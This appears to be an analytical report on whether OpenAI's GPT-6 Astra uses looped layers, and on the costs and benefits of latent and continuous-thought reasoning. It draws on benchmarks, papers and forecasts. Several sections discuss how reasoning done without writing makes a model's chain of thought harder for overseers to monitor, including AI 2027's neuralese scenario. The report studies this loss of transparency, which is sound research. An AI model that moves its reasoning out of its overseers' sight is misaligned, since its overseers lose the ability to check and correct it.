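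Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He complained of "confused reporting" but did not deny that Astra loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

The nearest thing to a confirmation is a Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does loop. But he paraphrases them, and The Information had already reported the limit, so he may have confused their remarks with that report. He also writes that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the number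 of loops since then for either GPT-6 Astra or its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The limit on depth is on the record, but the claim that Astra loops rests on an anonymous source and the lack of a denial. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to loop, but he points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

### How many loops the depth limit allows

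OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* assumes 120 for the sake of illustration, which would put the upper limit for Astra at 240 layer applications per token. Very different designs fit under that limit:

| Design | Layer applications per token | Layers of weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| 240 different layers, run once | 240 | 240 |
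| 120 layers, run twice | 240 | 120 |
| 60 layers, run four times | 240 | 60 |
| 100 layers, with the middle 50 run three times | 200 | 100 |

The forum post's guess that Astra has three or four loops is based on the assumption that it has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. Two loops would be just as plausible, since SMELT and Loopie both settled on two.

Pachocki's comparison is also with GPT-4, a model from 2023, rather than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't establish how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. Within the limit, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol if Sol has half the depth of GPT-4, or no deeper than Sol if Sol is already twice as deep as GPT-4.

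In any of these cases, Astra must still do much of its reasoning in writing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, found that Astra writes about 27,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting. Some of those tokens are answers or commands to other software, but each one gives the model another pass through its layers. Within Pachocki's limit, looping could make each pass at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, while writing gives the model thousands of passes. Hashim reaches the same conclusion.

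Looping doesn't prevent a model from writing out its reasoning, so Kahn is misleading when he writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Raschka describes Astra as a reasoning model that, like its predecessors, writes intermediate steps, although OpenAI hides most of them from users.

Astra also provides no evidence that continuous-thought methods work in frontier models. The reports describe only looping, which a developer could find useful even if every method based on Coconut failed on large models.

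### Fewer tokens at a higher price

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index and has a separate index for programming. It published results for Astra at launch and again on 9 September, after changing the mix of tests in the Intelligence Index. The launch figures below come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and from summaries of Artificial Analysis's results by Latent Space and Willison (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Costs and token counts are for both models at maximum effort.

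| Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | At launch | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61.2 against 60.9 | 53 against 47 |
| Output tokens per task | about 10% fewer | – |
| Cost per task | 75% higher | about 60% higher |
| Coding Agent Index | 67.0 against 65.1 | 62 against 55 |
| Tokens per programming task | about a third as many | about a third as many |
| Cost per programming task | about the same | about 15% higher |

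Astra's advantage over Sol depends heavily on the tasks. On the launch version of the Intelligence Index, Astra scored about the same as Sol, used almost as many tokens and cost much more. On the later version, it was six points ahead. It was ahead in programming both times and used far fewer tokens.

According to Raschka's reading of OpenAI's charts of accuracy against output length, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, although it doesn't use fewer at every effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that no other model it tested scored higher than Astra with as few tokens, at any setting from low to maximum.

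OpenAI also reports that Astra takes less time than Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of running times, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol.

Cost rose while token use fell because Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's current price. That price may be a poor guide to what the model costs to run. OpenAI may have set it to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same price per token and which Willison sees as Astra's main competitor.

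None of these figures measures computation. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol and equally wide, each token would take about twice as much arithmetic, so Astra would have to use half as many tokens to match Sol's total computation. It would use about two-thirds of Sol's computation in programming, where it used a third as many tokens, but 80% more than Sol on the Intelligence Index at launch, where it used 10% fewer tokens.

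Kahn writes that in studies, looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The comparisons at equal compute found much smaller savings, such as SMELT's 7% to 18% in training. Savings of half or more are realistic only for the memory needed to store weights.

### What else changed between Sol and Astra

In its announcement, OpenAI credits Astra's progress to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It hasn't published the size of Astra or Sol, so Astra could also be larger. Any of these changes could reduce the number of tokens Astra uses, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and abandons fewer attempts.

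Raschka thinks that better data and training methods explain most of Astra's success, that looping may have helped a little, and that The Information overestimated its contribution. He compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, so Sol uses about 44% fewer, and nobody has suggested that looping is the reason. Astra's saving over Sol in programming is larger, about two-thirds, but a saving of this kind doesn't require a new architecture.

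Some of Astra's token savings also come from taking fewer actions. On GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, it averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Its rating there was about 45 points lower than Sol's, so it may sometimes have stopped too early. More computation per token might help a model get things right the first time, but training can also teach it to finish sooner.

The software around a model also affects its performance and cost. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software, and that the same model scored 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own software, which lets it reuse earlier work. OpenAI also updated its programming tool Codex alongside Astra, and the 1.9-fold speedup it reports for one set of web tasks combines the effects of both.

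Estimates of how much looping contributed have to come from much smaller models. A comment quoted in the forum post overestimates the gain by applying the 1.38 multiplier for running layers twice to a whole model of Astra's class, concluding that 10 trillion looped parameters could perform like 13.8 trillion ordinary ones. In the iso-depth law, the multiplier covers only the looped layers, and the calculation also leaves out the compute needed for the second pass.

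### Answers without written reasoning

The main evidence for a larger role is what Astra can do when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Extra depth should help most in these tests, because the model can't make up for a lack of depth by writing more.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe a way to measure this ability. They and their colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 sets of tests and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. They also measured or estimated how long each question takes a person. For each model, they then fitted a curve for the probability of success on a question that takes a person time $t$:

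$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $a$ is negative because longer questions are harder. The model's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. On that trend, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up that used 37 of these tests, estimates Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. On the earlier trend, the horizon would have grown only from three minutes in April, when the earlier data ended, to about four in September. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

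The follow-up's figure is very uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, so the curve was almost flat and gave a horizon of two and a half hours for the short-answer questions. Adding ten imaginary tests with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all, cut this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests on which Astra's results hardly varied gave nine minutes. Even for GPT-5.5, the 95% interval runs from under one minute to just over an hour. Astra also had a different prompt, which made it better at answering immediately.

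The raw scores are clearer evidence of an improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
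| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Most of the largest gains are on tasks whose steps build on one another. One would expect this pattern from looping, which helped smaller models combine facts more than store them. Consistent with this, Astra's accuracy on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was only four points higher than Sol's. Sudoku is an exception, because it takes many dependent steps and Astra barely improved on it. The exam scores were already too high to rise much. Ordinary extra layers, or more training on puzzles, could have produced similar gains.

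Some of the improvement may have come with GPT-5.6, the generation between these two models. But *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is also much better than Sol at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites another test in which Astra's odds of solving a task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. The article treats Astra's looping as established and suggests that looping partly explains why the model writes less.

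A rough calculation shows that extra depth could be enough to explain the jump. According to the forum post, experiments with open models suggested that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon. Doubling the depth would then multiply the horizon by

$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$

which would take GPT-5.5's three minutes to about 19. That matches the estimate for Astra almost exactly, but the match is probably a coincidence. The post warns that the experiments had several confounders, and deeper models usually have more parameters as well. A repeated layer also adds less than a new one, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, if it is deeper at all.

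### Ordinary models are improving too

The rival explanation is that models learn to do more in each pass as their training improves, with or without loops. The time horizon was already growing with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were ordinary transformers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that better pretraining is making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives this as one of three reasons why written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models, and architecture isn't among them.

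Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to more intelligent models rather than "architecture changes".

A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), supports part of this account. It found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. But the study doesn't seem to rule out looping as a partial cause of the loss of transparency. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the researchers examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked that loss to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to greater ability.

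These explanations overlap, because looping during pretraining could be one reason pretraining improved. A model that predicts text better because of a second pass would appear in OpenAI's data as a better pretrained model. A correlation between pretraining quality and unwritten reasoning therefore can't show how much of either comes from the loops.

Whether a model writes down the factor that decided its answer may depend more on the model's depth than on whether it reaches that depth by looping. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found that the looped models were not substantially less likely to write down this factor. But running Ouro, a looped model, with eight loops instead of four made it less likely to do so on some tasks, including logic problems.

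Astra's jump is larger than expected from the earlier trend, which makes it plausible that extra depth contributed. But the trend is uncertain, with a doubling time anywhere from about five and a half months to almost two years, and a large improvement in pretraining could also put a model well above the trend.

### What OpenAI could disclose

The simplest useful disclosure OpenAI could make would be the depth of Sol and Astra on the same scale. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that AI companies publish such information, including a measure of how much computation a model can do in sequence without writing. If Astra is no deeper than Sol, extra depth can't explain its shorter reasoning. OpenAI could also publish the processor time per task, which would show whether using fewer tokens saves computation.

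Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum post, has asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra with many more loops and whether it would perform better. The answer would show whether the gains from extra loops fade after the first few, as they do in Ouro, or continue in a much larger model.

In November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model with open weights, so outsiders can count its loops and measure how much compute it uses. Artificial Analysis ranks it among the best models for its number of active parameters, but that measure favours looped models. Inkling 2 Mini also scored only 20 on the Intelligence Index, compared with Astra's 53, so it is limited evidence about frontier models.

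To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would need to train models with different numbers of passes, such as one, two and four, on the same data. Models with fewer passes would get more layers, width or experts so that every model used the same computation per token. OpenAI would then give all the models the same reinforcement learning and publish their accuracy at each level of computation per answer, including written reasoning. If the looped models were more accurate at the same total computation, we could attribute some of Astra's efficiency to looping.

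The models in this experiment wouldn't have to be as large as Astra. A series of smaller ones could show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. OpenAI has probably run something similar already, since a frontier training run is very expensive to risk on an untested design. Turning off the loops in the finished Astra would take less compute but be much less informative, because a model trained with loops can fail without them, as Ouro did, even if a model trained without loops would have done just as well as the looped one.

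## Whether gains of this size would justify adoption

A developer has reason to adopt latent reasoning if the savings outweigh the drawbacks over the life of a model. The drawbacks are extra training, any slowdown or extra memory use in serving, and lower accuracy. Some developers also count the loss of readable reasoning. Continuous thoughts are awkward to train and reduce accuracy on mathematics, so the published results justify using them mainly for narrow tasks with many users. The best looped designs save a modest share of training compute with no loss of accuracy, which is enough to interest a large developer.

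### Why continuous thoughts are slow to train

Ordinary training is fast because the text already exists. The model processes every position in one forward pass and learns from all its predictions together, since it doesn't have to produce the third word of a sentence before predicting the fourth.

Continuous thoughts aren't known in advance, so the model has to compute each one before starting the next. Coconut therefore needs $n + 1$ forward passes for $n$ thoughts, one for each thought and one for the remaining text. A KV cache avoids repeated work by storing earlier results, but *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* reports that the passes still have to run in order. The training signal then has to travel back through the whole chain. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) found that the time for a training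 step grew in proportion to the number of thoughts, with a slowdown of about ten times at ten thoughts.

The slowdown can be smaller. Yerram and colleagues found that a CODI training step with six thoughts took about twice as long as a step of their own method, C-MTP, which trains in a single pass. The gap was wider on a slightly larger model. C-MTP is also a latent method, so this result doesn't show how much slower CODI is than ordinary fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026), which presents another single-pass method, estimates that earlier methods take between 1.25 and 10 times as many resources to train, depending on the method and model.

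The length of the training schedule matters too. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that training the 1-billion-parameter Llama took about 38 GPU-hours with Coconut and 6 with CODI. Coconut training made five passes through the data in each of up to six latent stages, while CODI training made ten passes in total.

These methods took very little computing time to train, and a popular product would save that much quickly. In Ouali and colleagues' timings of the same Llama model, CODI saved 131 milliseconds per question compared with written reasoning, and Coconut saved 163. At that rate, CODI would save as much time as its training took after about 165,000 questions, and Coconut after about 840,000. This estimate assumes similar graphics cards and one question at a time. It also counts all of the latent methods' training time, although a model that writes its reasoning needs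 training too.

The computation required for training is therefore no great obstacle to fine-tuning a small model with six thoughts. Pretraining would be harder, because a text of 4,000 tokens with a thought at every position would take about 4,000 sequential passes instead of one. A developer could keep the processors busy by training on many texts at once, but beyond a certain number, adding more texts to each update helps little, and the run would still take far longer.

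### Approximating the sequence in parallel

*The Temporal Residual* and *Attention Latent Feedback*, both from November 2026, weaken this objection. Like the full-bandwidth transformer, their models keep their written tokens, pass hidden states from each position to the next, and train with a few parallel passes over the whole text. After $k$ passes, the first $k$ tokens have exactly the values that one-by-one processing would give, and the values for the rest are approximate.

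The papers differ on how many passes this takes. *Attention Latent Feedback* reports that two are enough and a third brings almost no improvement. *The Temporal Residual* uses six and trains the model only on the last two. It reports that a model trained with few passes does well with that number but gets worse as the approximation approaches the exact sequence the model follows when it writes text.

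As a rule of thumb, a backward pass, which is used to adjust the weights, takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training with six forward passes and two backward passes would then take about 3.3 times the arithmetic of ordinary training, and training with two of each would take about twice as much. That is a lot of extra computation for a whole pretraining run, but *The Temporal Residual* adds its feedback to a finished model, so the multiplier applies only to the additional training.

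Amos and colleagues avoid the sequence in another way. While their model reads the question, a small one-layer module writes short thoughts in ordinary words, and a second module compresses them into vectors that the model adds to the next few tokens. The training data supply the thoughts, so all positions can train together. They compared this method, Thinking States, with others on school maths, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

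| | Accuracy | Speed compared with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 60.5% | 1.0× |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 2.7× |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 3.1× |
| Answer with no reasoning | 34.1% | 5.6× |

Thinking States is cheaper to train and more accurate than Coconut, but its accuracy is still 18 points below that of written reasoning. These results give no reason to adopt Coconut, which was slower and slightly less accurate than answering immediately. Giving Coconut more thoughts improved it modestly but removed most of its speed advantage over written reasoning.

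### Reinforcement learning

Developers now improve reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. When the reasoning is written out, attempts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. Coconut's latent thoughts involve no randomness, so every attempt at a question goes through the same thoughts, and GRPO cannot compare them to find which work better.

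*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) creates the missing variety between attempts by switching off a random part of the network for each one, then switching off the same part when it updates the weights. This raised a Coconut model's score on GSM8K from 27.3% to 29.0%. The 1.7-point gain is not much larger than the sampling error on a test of that size, and the model still scored well below what ordinary written reasoning achieves.

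*Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that applying GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, directly to latent reasoning is unstable. Random noise can push a vector into a region that the model never learned to interpret, and learning from several correct routes at once can interfere with each of them. After changes to address these problems, the method gave stable gains and much shorter chains than GRPO with written reasoning. So reinforcement learning can work with latent reasoning, but nobody has yet shown this at the large scale where it works for text.

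Continuous thoughts have less of a disadvantage in this stage than in pretraining, because a model has to generate its attempts step by step whether it uses words or vectors. Text still has an advantage when the model learns from a finished attempt, because the tokens are fixed and the model can process them all in one pass. Continuous thoughts have to be computed in order again for the training signal to pass through them.

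### Serving many users

Few of the reported speedups were measured on busy servers, and whether they would hold there depends on the method's design. On GSM8K, CODI replaces about 27 tokens with six vectors. This reduces both the arithmetic and the number of steps, so most of the speedup should remain when many users share a processor.

KaVa and PCCoT are faster than written reasoning when serving one user, but they do about 2.7 times as much arithmetic. On a server already at its arithmetic limit, they could cost more than writing the reasoning out.

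The available tests are encouraging but don't settle the question. PCCoT's test on batches of questions used GPT-2, a tiny model, and WhisperRec measured server capacity on a recommendation system with very short answers.

Written reasoning also benefits from years of work on the software that serves language models. In one widely used technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This check is simple because tokens either match or don't, but vectors rarely match exactly, so a continuous-thought method would need a different test.

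### What lost accuracy costs

A saving in computation is worthwhile only if it exceeds the cost of the extra mistakes:

$s > \Delta p \cdot c$

Latent reasoning saves money overall only if $s > c\,\Delta p$, where $s$ is the saving per answer, $\Delta p$ is the increase in the share of wrong answers and $c$ is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose an answer with written reasoning costs one cent, and latent reasoning halves this but gets three more answers in a hundred wrong. Switching then pays off only if a mistake costs less than about 17 cents. A poor product recommendation may well cost less than that, but a wrong change to a program can cost far more, since an engineer can take an hour to find it.

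A three-point loss in accuracy is also close to the best case. On MATH, Yerram and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.8% with written reasoning. With CODI, it scored 12.4% using six vectors, 14.5% using ten and 13.0% using 20. A developer therefore can't recover the lost accuracy simply by adding vectors and giving up some of the speed.

Results on school maths may also overstate how well these methods work. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the problems in GSM8K-Aug, the usual training set, reduce to only 100 structures. When they held some structures back from training, CODI solved 27.1% of the unfamiliar three-step problems and 13.8% of the four-step ones, while C-MTP solved 42.9% and 24.0%. People will ask a general assistant many questions that don't follow a familiar pattern.

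The case for adopting LaTER is stronger because it keeps most of the written reasoning and its trained version lost no accuracy. It used one-third fewer tokens on AIME problems. That saving would easily justify the extra training if it held on a frontier model and against written reasoning that developers had worked equally hard to shorten.

### Looping and weeks of progress

Looping avoids most of these problems. The loop repeats layers instead of moving along the text, so the model can still process all positions in parallel during training. It also still outputs tokens, so the usual reinforcement learning methods apply.

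The best estimate of the gain comes from *SMELT*, which reports savings of 6.8% to 18.0% of training compute. Its looped and ordinary models trained most efficiently on almost the same amount of text per parameter. A developer switching to looped models could therefore keep existing plans for model size and data.

One way to judge a saving like this is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They modelled capability as

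$C = k \log F + b$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much extra compute helps and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three generations of Llama models gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

If the yearly factor is $g$, a saving of $s$ is worth

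$t = \frac{-\ln(1 - s)}{\ln g}$

years of progress. With $g = 6$, SMELT's range comes to about two to six weeks. The table shows how the answer changes with the rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 6.8% saving | 18% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (an older estimate) | 3.3 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 2.0 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| 9-fold (models with the most efficient algorithms) | 1.7 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
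| 50-fold (top of the range) | 0.9 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites, and the others come from Ho and colleagues. Their full range is 1 to 50, mainly because $k$ differs between the Llama generations. At a rate of 1, there is no yearly progress to compare with, so the calculation can't be done.

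The example also assumes that SMELT's saving would carry over to frontier training runs, although the study's own runs were far smaller, and that a saving measured by text prediction is an equal saving in capability. It further assumes that the rate of progress is the same at every scale, as Ho and colleagues do for lack of data, and that looping doesn't overlap with other improvements.

Looping would give a developer a one-time gain of only two to six weeks and wouldn't make later progress any faster. A two-month delay to rebuild the training and serving software would more than cancel that gain. Other published methods have much larger reported gains. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* reports that pretraining runs two to three times as fast if the model reads and predicts groups of neighbouring tokens for the first 20% to 40% of the run. By the same formula,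 that would be worth 20 to 32 weeks, and the finished model has an ordinary architecture. But this result also comes from models far below frontier size, with 10 billion parameters, and large gains in small experiments don't always hold at larger scales.

The stronger argument favors adoption. If a sixfold yearly improvement came entirely from gains like SMELT's, it would take between 9 and 25 of them a year. Some progress probably comes in larger jumps, but a developer that turned down every gain of 7% to 18% would soon fall behind competitors that accepted them. On a billion-dollar training run, the saving would be $68 million to $180 million, and the developer could use the design again for the next model. Frontier labs rarely publish their adoption decisions, so there is little public evidence of how large a gain they require.

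Serving costs could still cancel the training savings, because SMELT's looped model may take longer per token than the ordinary one. If a developer spends as much on serving as on training, looping saves money overall as long as it raises serving costs by less than the 6.8% to 18% it saves in training. If serving costs three times as much as training, the limit falls to between 2% and 6%. Without measured running times, nobody knows whether the design stays below that limit.

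The extra depth also slows each training step. Developers want to finish a run within months, before their hardware and methods are out of date, so a deeper model may have to train on fewer batches of text. This slowdown should be manageable with two passes through half the layers, but it would be much harder to accept with dozens of loops.

On balance, the performance evidence is good enough for a large developer to test looping at its own scale, and to adopt it if the saving holds and serving doesn't slow down much. Several developers have already adopted looping. Nanbeige4.2-3B, Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini are looped models, and Astra reportedly is too.

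### How the forecasts have fared

Early forecasts about adoption often covered both families, or described a much more radical design than the looped models that developers have released since.

Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, from April 2025, discussed both Coconut and Huginn. Shibo Hao, who led the Coconut work, expected latent reasoning to need more time and research to become mainstream. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in existing designs and were unlikely to switch soon because it would take so much re-engineering. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist who worked on neither model, thought the idea could be a "big game changer". But he said that models learn from text to reason as people do, and warned that a continuous space could lead them to unhelpful patterns.

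The report that Astra loops came 17 months later. If it is right, Hao's forecast was too cautious about looping, which needed less re-engineering than he seems to have expected. His forecast has held up for continuous thoughts, since there is no public report of a frontier model that reasons in long chains of vectors. The results on MATH suggest that re-engineering isn't the only obstacle to building one.

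*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development also from April 2025, is about those long chains, which it calls neuralese. In the story, a fictional company makes a breakthrough in March 2027 that lets its model reason for a long time without writing. The expected benefit is that the model can pass on more information, which the scenario estimates could be over 1,000 times as much. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. In experiments so far, models have used little of the hidden state's extra capacity.

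AI 2027 guessed that labs hadn't adopted latent reasoning because the gain was small compared with the loss of parallel training. It forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and more of the training would take place after pretraining.

The measured slowdowns support the first part of that explanation, but slow training can't be the whole reason. C-MTP trains in parallel, and it did as badly as CODI on MATH. Labs may have held back mainly because continuous thoughts weren't accurate enough, regardless of training speed. As for the forecast, *The Temporal Residual* and *Attention Latent Feedback* are the kind of better technique it predicted, while reinforcement learning on continuous thoughts has so far brought only small gains in models like Coconut. Astra doesn't confirm the forecast, because its depth per token is limited and it still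 writes out its reasoning.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected a somewhat later date. In August 2025, their median answer to *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was June 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and September 2028. By November 2025, the number of forecasters had grown from 13 to 49 and the estimate had moved to December 2027.
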